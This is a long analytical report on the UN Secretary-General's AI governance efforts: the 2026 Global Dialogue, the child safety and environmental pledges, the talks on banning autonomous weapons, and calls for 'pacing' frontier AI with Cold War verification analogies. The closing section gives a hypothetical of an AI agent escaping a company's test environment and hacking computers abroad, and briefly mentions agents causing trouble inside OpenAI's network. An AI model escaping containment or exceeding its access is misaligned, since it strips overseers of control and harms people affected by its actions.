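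The president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as co-chairs. For 2026 they were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The ITU and UNESCO coordinate the secretariat, working with Gill's office. The Assembly provided no new money, so the Secretary-General has to find staff within existing resources, and delegates from poorer countries depend on voluntary contributions for travel.

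Organisations outside government also speak at the Dialogue. In Geneva, the head of Current AI, a non-profit partnership that aims to build AI in the public interest from open-source components, spoke between the Chilean and Russian representatives. Such organisations could also apply to help lead the thematic discussions.

After each session the co-chairs write a summary, which governments do not negotiate. Some had wanted more than a summary. The June 2025 draft resolution still referred to a future General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which CADE describes as a contentious point. The July draft replaced this with a negotiated declaration. The final text provides only for consultations, in which the co-chairs of the second Dialogue will seek governments' agreement on "common understandings on priority areas" for the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact. Companies and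 civil society can submit views, but only governments take part in the consultations.

There are practical reasons to settle for a summary. Two days is far too short for 193 states to negotiate a text, and the co-chairs can record disagreements that negotiators would have to resolve or delete. Countries that reject international rules on AI can also attend without having to block anything. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported shortly before the session that the United States opposes global AI standards, but the country still sent a speaker to Geneva.

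No government has agreed to any of the summary, so it commits governments to even less than the Compact does.

### From the launch to the first session

Guterres and the General Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, launched the Dialogue in New York on 25 September 2025, during the week of the general debate. In *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock (2025) said it was meant to give every country a voice in shaping AI. She worried that a few companies and countries held most of the technology, that rules were too slow, and that AI's energy demand could worsen the climate crisis. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, Guterres wanted the Dialogue to help make AI systems safe, bring national rules closer together and encourage open innovation.

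The co-chairs then held six months of consultations, which drew over 1,500 written submissions. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group of respondents to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The first session took place at Geneva's Palexpo conference centre on 6 and 7 July 2026. At the closing ceremony, Tammsaar spoke of more than 4,200 registered participants and nearly 170 member states, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs' later summary gave lower figures: over 3,000 participants and 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers. The higher figures are probably for registration and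 the lower ones for attendance. Guterres said at the opening that 193 nations were taking part, which was wrong on either count, since about 30 of the 193 entitled to take part did not.

Participants discussed four themes: AI's opportunities and its effects on society, the divide between countries that have AI and those that do not, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights with human oversight. In a final plenary, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", they compared the UN's work with that of other forums.

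### Guterres's speech in Geneva

Guterres opened the session with three warnings drawn from the Scientific Panel's report. The first was about speed. The internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two, and AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight. He said institutions built to govern machines that follow commands "are not ready for machines that decide". The second was about power, because a handful of companies and countries hold the computing power, data and talent behind the most advanced systems. The third was about truth. AI-generated lies can now be as persuasive as the truth, and people can dismiss real evidence as fake.

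He then named four priorities. On safety, he asked for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods of evaluating and verifying its risks. He argued that incompatible national rules would raise costs and protect nobody. His red lines were that AI must never strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and that humans must make the decisions in justice, health care and policing, and answer for them. He did not say how anyone would enforce these limits. To build capacity, he asked governments to support a network of training centres and a global fund.

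His fourth priority was transparency, a word he used only for AI's consumption of energy, water and land. He did not ask companies to disclose safety tests or incidents, although the Panel has no access to that information.

Guterres also repeated his call for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the Dialogue cannot discuss. News reports such as L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026) led with his remark about vibe-coding, which means letting AI write software without looking closely at the result. He said vibe-coding could do wonders, but "we cannot vibe-code the future of humanity".

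### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The speech's main new proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge, with three rules for any system that a child can reach.

1. No company should release such a system without safety testing designed for children and independent oversight.
2. No company should let its AI generate sexual images of children, and every company must detect, report and remove them.
3. When a child shows signs of distress, the system must stop and connect the child to real human support.

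The first rule would change the most because children can reach almost any public chatbot, so it would apply to most consumer AI. Guterres did not say who would provide the oversight. Companies have reasons to hesitate. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* describes a discussion in which participants said that testing for child safety takes time and money, can delay a product, and may expose a company to legal claims or damage its reputation. They suggested a credible label or certificate to reward companies that do it.

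Several large companies had already promised part of what the second rule covers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that signed voluntary principles against AI-generated child abuse material two years earlier, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024). The third rule depends on services the companies do not control. A chatbot can end a conversation, but it can connect a child with a counsellor only if one who speaks the child's language is on duty.

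It was also unclear who should sign the pledge. Johnson wrote that Guterres wanted nations to adopt it, but all three rules impose duties on companies. Guterres named no company that had accepted them.

The next day, governments and UN agencies launched a Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence at the Dialogue. UN News' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026) lists 17 member countries, including Brazil, France, Indonesia, Japan and Kenya, and six founding UN bodies. It also mentions technology companies as members but names none. The coalition's members promised to share evidence and to give children a say in how companies design AI systems. Joining the coalition does not commit a company to the pledge's three rules.

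### The AI Environmental Transparency Initiative

Guterres had proposed the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative two weeks earlier, on 23 June, at London Climate Action Week. He asked every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprints of its systems, and to commit to running all its data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The idea came from a United Nations University report on AI's environmental costs, according to the university's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026).

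Guterres said in London that by 2030 data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries. They could also use enough water to meet the "basic needs" of everyone in sub-Saharan Africa for a year, according to the United Nations' *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY*. In Geneva he left out the word "basic", which makes the same amount of water sound much larger.

Guterres's demand for renewable power is hard to meet. Renewables supply about 27 percent of the electricity data centres use, and coal about 30 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in *AI companies should release environmental impact, commit to clean energy* (St. John, 2026). Amazon and Google had already made plans for cleaner power, but these include nuclear energy, which produces little carbon but is not renewable. A company could therefore meet its own climate commitment without meeting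 Guterres's demand.

Publishing a footprint should be easier, since a company can do it without changing its product. In Geneva, Guterres said that "a few companies have taken first steps", again without naming any. *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens* (Karim, 2026) reports that he repeated his request on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Without a list of companies and an agreed way of measuring footprints, outsiders can hardly tell whether these steps go beyond ordinary sustainability reporting.

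### Where countries differed

The clearest disagreement in Geneva was over human rights, though it showed more in what the national statements omitted than in open argument. *Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars, compares those statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye.

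The United States sent Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, who talked about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. The EU's speaker, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Russia's deputy minister for digital development complained that developers, cloud providers and chip makers sometimes restrict access to their technology, and offered to share Russia's experience of training models on national values. Romania welcomed talks between the leading AI powers and hoped the talks would deepen.

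Nearly everyone could support wider access to AI and help for governments to set conditions on it. EJIL: Talk! considers this the one recurring theme on which the Dialogue could deliver commitments. Access is easy to agree on because countries without AI want it and those that have it want customers. The scholars found little in the statements about where governments should deal with AI's dangers to peace and security.

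### What the session changed

López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the session. They saw four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds promise for development, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
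- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on it together.

Governments had accepted most of this in the Compact two years earlier, and the clearest addition is the stress on children. The four areas do not include common baselines for frontier AI, Guterres's first request, although safety was one of the four themes and most groups outside government had ranked safety first. Tammsaar said at the closing that the safety discussion had covered a shared minimum baseline and common technical standards, but the co-chairs evidently did not find enough agreement to list common baselines among the four areas.

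The meeting had some practical results. Seventeen countries joined the children's coalition, and the Panel presented its findings to governments that had never had a scientific assessment of AI written for them. UN agencies relaunched an online guide to their AI work, which lists more than 1,000 initiatives. A UNESCO official told the meeting that only 87 initiatives involve more than one UN body, which suggests that the UN's own AI work is poorly coordinated.

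The session placed no new obligations on governments or companies. Tammsaar more or less conceded this when he said that the gap was one of "practical mechanisms", and he passed on a challenge to come to the next session with "named, supported, and result-oriented commitments". He had hoped the meeting would be AI's "San Francisco moment", after the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945, but they signed no treaty in Geneva.

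### One more forum for talk?

Tanner and colleagues report that experts who met on 23 July to discuss the summer's AI summits had mixed views of the Dialogue. Several were optimistic, and more than one saw it as the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. EJIL: Talk! made a similar complaint, that "dialogues are not concurrent monologues". The format encourages monologues. Ministers read prepared statements in turn, the list of speakers ran into the second day, and López said at the end that she hoped for more time to hear everyone.

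PassBlue's *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side* (2026) argues that the UN has no oversight of the companies that produce frontier AI, most of which are in the United States and China. Neither country seems keen to open its laboratories to outsiders. The article points out that nuclear inspections also looked politically impossible in 1953, four years before the IAEA began work. That is a reason to keep asking for AI inspections, but the Dialogue has no means of bringing about an agency to carry them out.

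Defenders usually answer that most countries had no seat anywhere else. The Advisory Body supports them with its finding that 118 countries were in none of the seven initiatives it examined, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* calls the UN the only universal platform for shaping global governance. The defenders' claim is slightly overstated, because those seven initiatives were outside the UN, and UNESCO's members had already agreed on AI ethics in 2021. But the Dialogue was the first meeting of all UN members devoted to governing AI, according to the European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, also value it because other opportunities for countries and civil society to cooperate are shrinking fast.

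The defenders are right about attendance, but attendance is worth little if the participants decide nothing. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Baerbock was asked that week how the UN could offer the global South more than "a performative seat at the table", she replied that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible". Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, thought binding global frameworks were out of reach in the current political climate. Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now viewed the Dialogue more favourably than the AI for Good summit that followed it, saying the Dialogue had warned of humanitarian risks while the summit spent the week listening to industry.

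The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that including everyone gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also pulls it towards the lowest common denominator, and that better organisation cannot remove this tension. The next co-chairs will have to deal with it directly, because they must find common understandings and not merely describe what was said. Baerbock's successor appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea to the role on 16 October. They will hold the second session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Governments have not firmly planned any sessions after that, but the Assembly can decide whether to hold a third when it reviews the Compact.

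## Seeking a ban on autonomous weapons by 2026

Governments kept military AI out of the Compact, the Panel and the Dialogue, so Guterres had to pursue limits on autonomous weapons elsewhere in the UN. This was the only AI task for which he set a deadline early, asking for a binding treaty by 2026. When that year's main conference on the subject ended in Geneva on 21 November, governments had not agreed to start negotiating one.

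### How the request changed

Guterres called autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" in 2018. He has also called them "politically unacceptable", according to Jurist's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). He asked for a ban in his 2021 address to the general debate but did not name a date for it until July 2023.

On 18 July 2023, Guterres told the Security Council that his forthcoming policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, would ask governments to finish negotiating a legally binding instrument by 2026. In the *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described the weapons to be banned as those that "function without human control or oversight" and cannot comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars may be fought and protects civilians. The second condition made the request cautious,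 because armies are already forbidden to use weapons that cannot comply with the law, and a treaty in those words would mostly have made that existing prohibition explicit.

He went further that October in a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps develop the laws of war. In *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General and the President*, they asked governments to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, and machines with the discretion to kill people without human involvement. They wanted limits on all other autonomous weapons, covering where, when and for how long armies use them, what the weapons may strike and with how much force. People would also have to be able to supervise the weapons and switch them off in time.

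Under this plan, a ship could presumably keep a gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles. The ICRC has written that "the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons", only the most unacceptable ones. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), an AP report, notes that the two leaders stopped short of a blanket ban. In speeches, Guterres usually just says "ban", which is easier to remember but sounds broader than what he and the ICRC proposed.

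Guterres asked for less as the deadline approached. In September 2025 he still wanted governments to conclude a binding instrument "by next year", according to UN News (2025). Early in 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks in Geneva, said the talks would realistically miss the deadline, which was not part of their remit anyway, ThePrint reported. When Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal on 25 August 2026, they wrote that "negotiations must begin now" but gave no date for finishing them.

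### Two routes to a treaty

The first route is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. The convention is a framework to which members add protocols that each ban or restrict one type of weapon. They have agreed on five protocols, most recently one on explosive remnants of war in 2003. Members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

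A group of government experts has discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2016. In 2023 members told the group to draw up "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This let the group draft possible rules but not decide whether they would be binding. Its chair produced a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was good enough to start negotiations, and by September 2026 more than 70 countries supported using it as a basis.

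The other route is the General Assembly, which can decide by vote. In 2016 it voted to start negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, over the objections of most nuclear-armed states. Governments adopted the treaty the following year, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons face the same choice, because Russia or the United States can block a treaty that needs consensus, and both can stay out of one that the Assembly approves by vote.

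Since 2023 the Assembly has considered a resolution on autonomous weapons every year. The last vote in the table is from its First Committee, which handles disarmament and includes all 193 member states. The full Assembly normally votes on the committee's texts in December.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | Who voted against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023, full Assembly | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
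| December 2024, full Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025, full Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| October 2026, First Committee | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

Russia and Belarus opposed all four resolutions. The United States voted for the first two and, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, against the other two. This was a serious loss for Guterres because a US objection carries much more weight than one from Belarus.

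None of these resolutions opened negotiations. The 2023 text asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and the 2024 text arranged informal talks in New York. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that governments called on the CCW in 2026 to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The majority could win votes in the General Assembly, but it was asking for action in the CCW, where its opponents had a veto.

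One reason for that choice is that the armies most likely to use autonomous weapons belong to CCW members, and a treaty without them would mainly restrain countries that had no plans to build such weapons. Another is that a country that feels threatened may regret a ban its neighbour never joined. European states have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning landmines because of threats from Russia, as ThePrint notes. But the choice left supporters with no way forward if Russia or the United States refused.

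### The Seventh Review Conference

CCW members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh was due to run from 16 to 20 November 2026. Guterres and Spoljaric had called it the "clearest path available" to negotiations. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in both 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted twenty-five days and a draft in 2027. Both plans would have produced a draft only after Guterres's 2026 deadline.

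Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority then backed a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted a one-year deadline, but the proposal changed repeatedly in closed meetings. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives this account of the last two days:

- Thursday evening: The main parts of the text are in square brackets, which mark wording in dispute. "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate".
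- Friday afternoon: A new draft proposes a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seems to understand.
- Friday night: Supporters of a treaty give up the protocol and accept "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- About 2:00 on Saturday: The draft still includes the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objects to both.
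- By 3:30: "Elaborate" has replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions have gone.

Løvold's newsletter openly favours a treaty, and its account relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors. But Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the same result. The expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus, and governments will decide only at the end whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

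Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward" and pointed out that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The defence has some merit, because the group previously had to write only elements of an instrument and now has to write the instrument itself. The ICRC (2026) regretted that governments had not agreed to a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". The critics have the better case, because Russia and the United States can still block the text while the group is writing it and again when members choose its legal form.

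*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, suggests firm backing in its title. Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, so the number of supporters depends on whether states that are only open to negotiations are counted. Either way, supporters had enough votes to win, but the CCW does not decide by voting.

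### What the two sides disagree about

Guterres and Spoljaric define autonomous weapons as those that strike "without human intervention". This covers both machines that seek out and attack people and missile defence systems that have only seconds to react. Governments that rely on such defences have good reason to reject a ban on everything within the definition. The two-part plan largely resolves this objection because it would restrict most of these weapons rather than ban them.

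It is less clear when a weapon is too unpredictable to be legal. Guterres and Spoljaric wrote that machine learning is "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself", and that letting it control weapons is unacceptably dangerous. This is loosely worded, since engineers can stop training a model and test the fixed version before anyone uses it. Read strictly, the appeal would rule out any autonomous weapon that uses a trained model to recognise targets, including a large share of modern designs. Negotiators would have to settle how much testing makes a weapon predictable enough.

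They would also have to decide what human control requires. The rolling text uses the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which leaves room for different answers. One army might require an operator to approve every strike, while another might let a commander choose an area and a type of target in advance and leave the rest to the weapon. The argument for the looser rule is that a drone that needs an operator's approval is useless when the enemy jams its signal, and that a commander can still limit what an autonomous drone attacks. The ICRC and its supporters reply that a commander who launches a weapon without knowing whom or what it will hit has not really made the decision to kill. The joint appeal's limits on time, area and targets are meant to address both concerns, but the appeal does not specify how long a weapon may operate.

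The widest disagreement is over whether new law is needed at all. Russia argues that international humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. This argument has some substance, because the law requires attackers to distinguish between soldiers and civilians and avoid disproportionate harm whatever weapon they use, and commanders are responsible for the attacks they order. Russia has also argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

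The United States prefers voluntary rules. In December 2024, when it still supported the Assembly's resolutions, it said that nearly 60 governments had committed to its guidelines for military AI. Under the guidelines, senior officials should oversee the development and use of AI in weapons. Governments can revise such guidelines as the technology changes, but they can also abandon them more easily than a treaty during a war, when they most want an advantage.

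Guterres and Spoljaric agree that existing law applies, but argue that states can interpret its general rules differently when no agreement deals with autonomous weapons. The law forbids commanders to attack civilians, for example, but does not settle whether a person must look at each target. The ICRC adds that clear rules would spare weapons developers costly redesigns and legal risks.

Better technology might weaken some of these arguments. If autonomous weapons became more accurate than soldiers, they might kill fewer civilians, and a ban could then lead to more deaths. Guterres and the ICRC also argue that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. An ICRC expert quoted by Jurist said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations". This argument will not persuade someone who cares only about the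 number of deaths. But Guterres has treated it as a moral line since 2018, and it explains why he wants a prohibition and not just better testing.

A treaty would also be hard to verify. The same drone may fly with or without an operator, and an inspector cannot tell from the outside what its software will do. It is even hard to establish whether armies have already used such weapons. Pakistan's defence minister told the Security Council in September 2025 that autonomous munitions had been used in its recent conflict with India, but according to ABC News, the UN and the Red Cross had still not confirmed any battlefield use in August 2026. A treaty could still help without inspections, because most officers follow written orders and most arms companies want to sell legal products, but it would not stop a government determined to cheat.

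### Guterres at the Security Council

In the Security Council, Guterres could put his case directly to the five permanent members. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, the United States the second in December 2024, and South Korea a third in September 2025. Guterres spoke at all three and mentioned autonomous weapons each time.

At the first, he warned that terrorists, criminals and governments could use AI to cause death and destruction on a huge scale. He said AI would be hard to govern because powerful models were already publicly available, people could move them around the world almost without trace, and private companies led their development. He also asked governments to agree on norms for military AI in general, on oversight of AI in counter-terrorism, and on the principle that people must never give up control of nuclear weapons.

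By the second meeting, Guterres was more worried about what armies were already doing. He said that algorithms had reportedly helped make life-and-death decisions and that recent wars had become testing grounds for military AI. He wanted governments to avoid combining AI with nuclear weapons "at all costs", according to the official record, the UN Security Council's *9821st meeting* (2024). He also warned that humanity's fate must never be left to "the black box of an algorithm". In September 2025 he said that decisions on using nuclear weapons "must rest with humans — not machines", according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

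Guterres came closer to getting what he wanted on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The American and Chinese speakers both cited this in the Council the next month, though neither credited Guterres. The affirmation was only a political statement, and it did not include Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal. It was also easier to make than a ban on autonomous weapons, because few generals want a computer to start a nuclear war, but many want drones that keep working when the enemy jams them.

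The Council adopted no rules on AI at these meetings. The closest it came was a statement drafted by Switzerland in October 2024, in which members promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. The *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) by Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, explains that members disagreed about whether the Council should address AI at all. Some thought it had to keep up with technology to prevent threats to peace. Others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums, where more countries have a say.

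Russia objected most strongly. In December 2024 its ambassador, Vasily Nebenzia, said that the Council was the wrong platform for a global issue and that it was "still premature" to discuss rules of behaviour for weapons that use AI. He recommended the CCW's expert group for military questions, though he complained that its members had not yet agreed on basic terms. The Council has only 15 members, so the argument for a more inclusive forum is reasonable. But Russia later refused to let the CCW negotiate either, which makes it hard to believe that the choice of forum was its main concern.

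The American position reversed between the second meeting and the third. At the second, Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the Council that its members needed to help "set, update and eventually enforce" international norms on AI. Nine months later, under Trump, the United States told the Council that it rejected all attempts by international bodies to "assert centralized control" over AI. Either Russia or the United States could have vetoed a binding resolution, and by then both had made their opposition clear.

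Guterres mostly asked members to lead by example and debate his proposals. The Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026. On 24 November, three days after the Geneva conference ended, it held a debate on technology and conflict. Spoljaric argued there that no weapon should put warfare beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

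## Asking for safeguards on the most powerful AI: the final address and after

In his last autumn in office, Guterres asked for safeguards on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. On 16 September 2026 he told reporters in New York that the world faced three existential threats: "runaway artificial intelligence", the climate crisis and deepening inequalities. He gave nearly half his remarks to AI, according to Global Issues' *AI, climate and conflicts top Guterres’s agenda ahead of General Assembly* (2026).

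His language had hardened since he launched the Advisory Body in October 2023, when he declined to go into doomsday scenarios. As late as 17 July 2026, he opened a speech in Shanghai, published as *Secretary-General* (2026), by saying that AI could be "humanity's greatest opportunity in the 21st century", and only then said that it could become one of its greatest risks. In September he used "existential" rather loosely, since inequality does not threaten human survival as runaway AI might, but he now put AI first on the list.

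People who build AI had been warning that it was developing faster than anyone's understanding of its risks, and some wanted a pause. CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026) describes growing calls for a slowdown from AI companies, though Trump had just played down the danger.

Guterres said that the world could not ignore such concerns, and AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026) reports that he urged competitors in AI to work together on the threats. He did not ask for a pause. He thought voluntary pauses would not solve the problem if they were isolated, unevenly applied and impossible to verify. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we need more than good intentions" if AI development ought to slow when the risks become too great.

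A company that stops alone may be overtaken. If nobody can check, a company can announce that it has stopped and carry on in secret. If the terms are tougher for some developers than for others, those with the toughest terms will want to leave the agreement. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has set out almost the same requirements. It wrote that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

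Any company can use this reasoning as an excuse to continue, saying that it would stop if the others did, and then nobody stops. A pause by one company is also more useful than Guterres allowed when the danger comes from one particular model, because the company that holds the model back prevents the accident whatever its rivals do. His argument works better against the hope that a few responsible companies could slow the whole field.

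### The final address

Guterres's last speech to the general debate, on 22 September, was about power. He said the future would depend on "four great tests of power": over war and peace, wealth, the climate and AI, according to ABC News' *UN chief says power has polarized the world* (2026), an AP report. He also described power moving from governments to a handful of companies and individuals, and from people to machines. In the Russian text of the speech, published by the Moscow news site ИноСМИ as *Путь к многополярности* (2026), he adds that AI agents are behaving more and more unpredictably and that AI has advanced fast enough to surprise its creators.

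He opened the passage on AI by saying that data, computing capacity and algorithms increasingly determine the balance of power, as territory, industry and finance used to. Moyo (2026), in *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*, quotes him calling this new power "highly-concentrated" and saying that it was advancing faster than people could understand its consequences. He recalled his 2017 warning and said, "The danger is technology without accountability". He also named capability without oversight and decision-making without transparency as dangers.

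That diagnosis fits many of the harms he had spoken about since 2018, such as surveillance, disinformation and bias. Someone chose to build or use those systems, and a court or regulator could hold that person responsible. The diagnosis fits loss of control less well. The Scientific Panel had found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Accountability would give a company a strong reason to be careful, but the company could still build an AI agent that it does not know how to restrain.

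Guterres then drew a comparison with the Cold War, when rivals set up ways to reduce misunderstandings, manage escalation and prevent catastrophe. He asked the countries with the most advanced AI to do the same by warning one another about new safety risks, testing and evaluating systems together, and moving towards common safeguards. He listed what the UN had already built (the Compact, the Dialogue and the Panel) and said that the next phase should bring "responsible pacing" of AI development and a multilateral risk management framework with independent oversight. He ended by discussing developing countries, children and autonomous weapons.

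Much of this was familiar, as a comparison with his earlier requests shows.

| Request of 22 September 2026 | Earlier version | New? |
|---|---|---|
| Share information about emerging safety risks | In May 2023 he wanted governments and developers to record and report cases of harm | In part: he now asked the leading AI countries to warn one another |
| Cooperate on testing and evaluation | In July 2026 he asked for common methods of evaluating frontier AI | In part: from common methods to joint work |
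| Work towards common safeguards | Universal guardrails in 2025, common baselines in July 2026 | No |
| Pace AI development responsibly | None in his earlier general debate addresses | Yes |
| Agree on a risk management framework with independent oversight | In June 2023 he favoured an AI agency modelled on the IAEA | The framework is new, the wish for an overseer is not |
| Include developing countries in AI's benefits | In his speeches since 2017 | No |
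| Keep children from being test subjects for unregulated systems | The AI Child Safety Pledge of July 2026 | No |
| Leave life-and-death decisions to people | In his speeches since 2018 | No |

The request for pacing is the most important addition. Guterres had previously asked governments to catch up with AI by making rules faster, but now he also suggested that AI development might have to wait for those rules. At the press conference he had talked about identifying when increasingly powerful systems may need stronger safeguards or "additional measures", which comes close to saying that there is a point at which developers should slow down.

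"Pacing" can mean several things, however. A company could keep training bigger models as fast as it liked but release them to the public more slowly. It could finish testing one model before training the next, or all the leading developers could agree on a ceiling and raise it only as safety research progressed. The first option puts little burden on a company but does nothing about accidents inside the company's own network, which is where OpenAI's agents caused trouble in the summer of 2026. The last would deal with such accidents but would require a kind of agreement between rivals that governments have never made about software.

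### How far the nuclear comparison goes

Guterres had already made this comparison in September 2025, when he told the Security Council that governments had met earlier dangers, "from nuclear arms control to aviation safety", by agreeing to rules and building institutions, according to UN News. The comparison is natural for a Secretary-General because the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other at least as much as the United States and China do today. But the Cold War arrangements served very different purposes, and some would be much easier to copy than others.

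Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when important messages had taken hours to arrive. It was a teletype link with no means of verification, so either side could have lied over it. In 1971 the two governments also promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion. Neither agreement required inspectors, only that each government believe staying silent was more dangerous than being embarrassed.

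The United States and China could have something similar for AI fairly quickly. If an AI agent escaped an American company's test environment and began breaking into computers in China, the Chinese government would see a cyberattack from the United States and might retaliate. If the American government quickly explained that it was an accident and shared technical details that helped stop the agent, both countries would benefit, even if they agreed on nothing else. They would have to define which incidents are serious enough to report, and the company would have to tell the American government first.

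Limits on weapons were harder. In 1972 the first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Each side checked the other by satellite, and both promised not to interfere with the satellites or hide things from them. Negotiators chose to count launchers because satellites could photograph silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. The agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries went on fitting several to each missile, and their arsenals grew while they kept to the agreement.

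On-site inspections came with a 1987 treaty that eliminated a whole class of medium-range missiles. Each side's inspectors watched the other side destroy its missiles, visited its bases, and kept a permanent watch outside one of its missile factories. Under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, inspectors could also check how many warheads a missile carried. The host country could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning how they were built.

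The nearest AI equivalent of a missile silo is a large data centre. It holds specialised chips that a few manufacturers make, and it uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could count the chips and estimate how much computing power a country has. This would be a useful start, but a chip count leaves out most of the information that an agreement on pacing would require.

One problem is that a company can use the same chips to train a new model and to run an old one for customers, so a data centre that has paused training may look the same from outside as one that has not. Inspectors would need trustworthy records of what the chips were doing, or hardware that kept such records, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets. The covers on the warheads suggest that clever procedures can ease that worry, but somebody would have to invent such procedures for computing.

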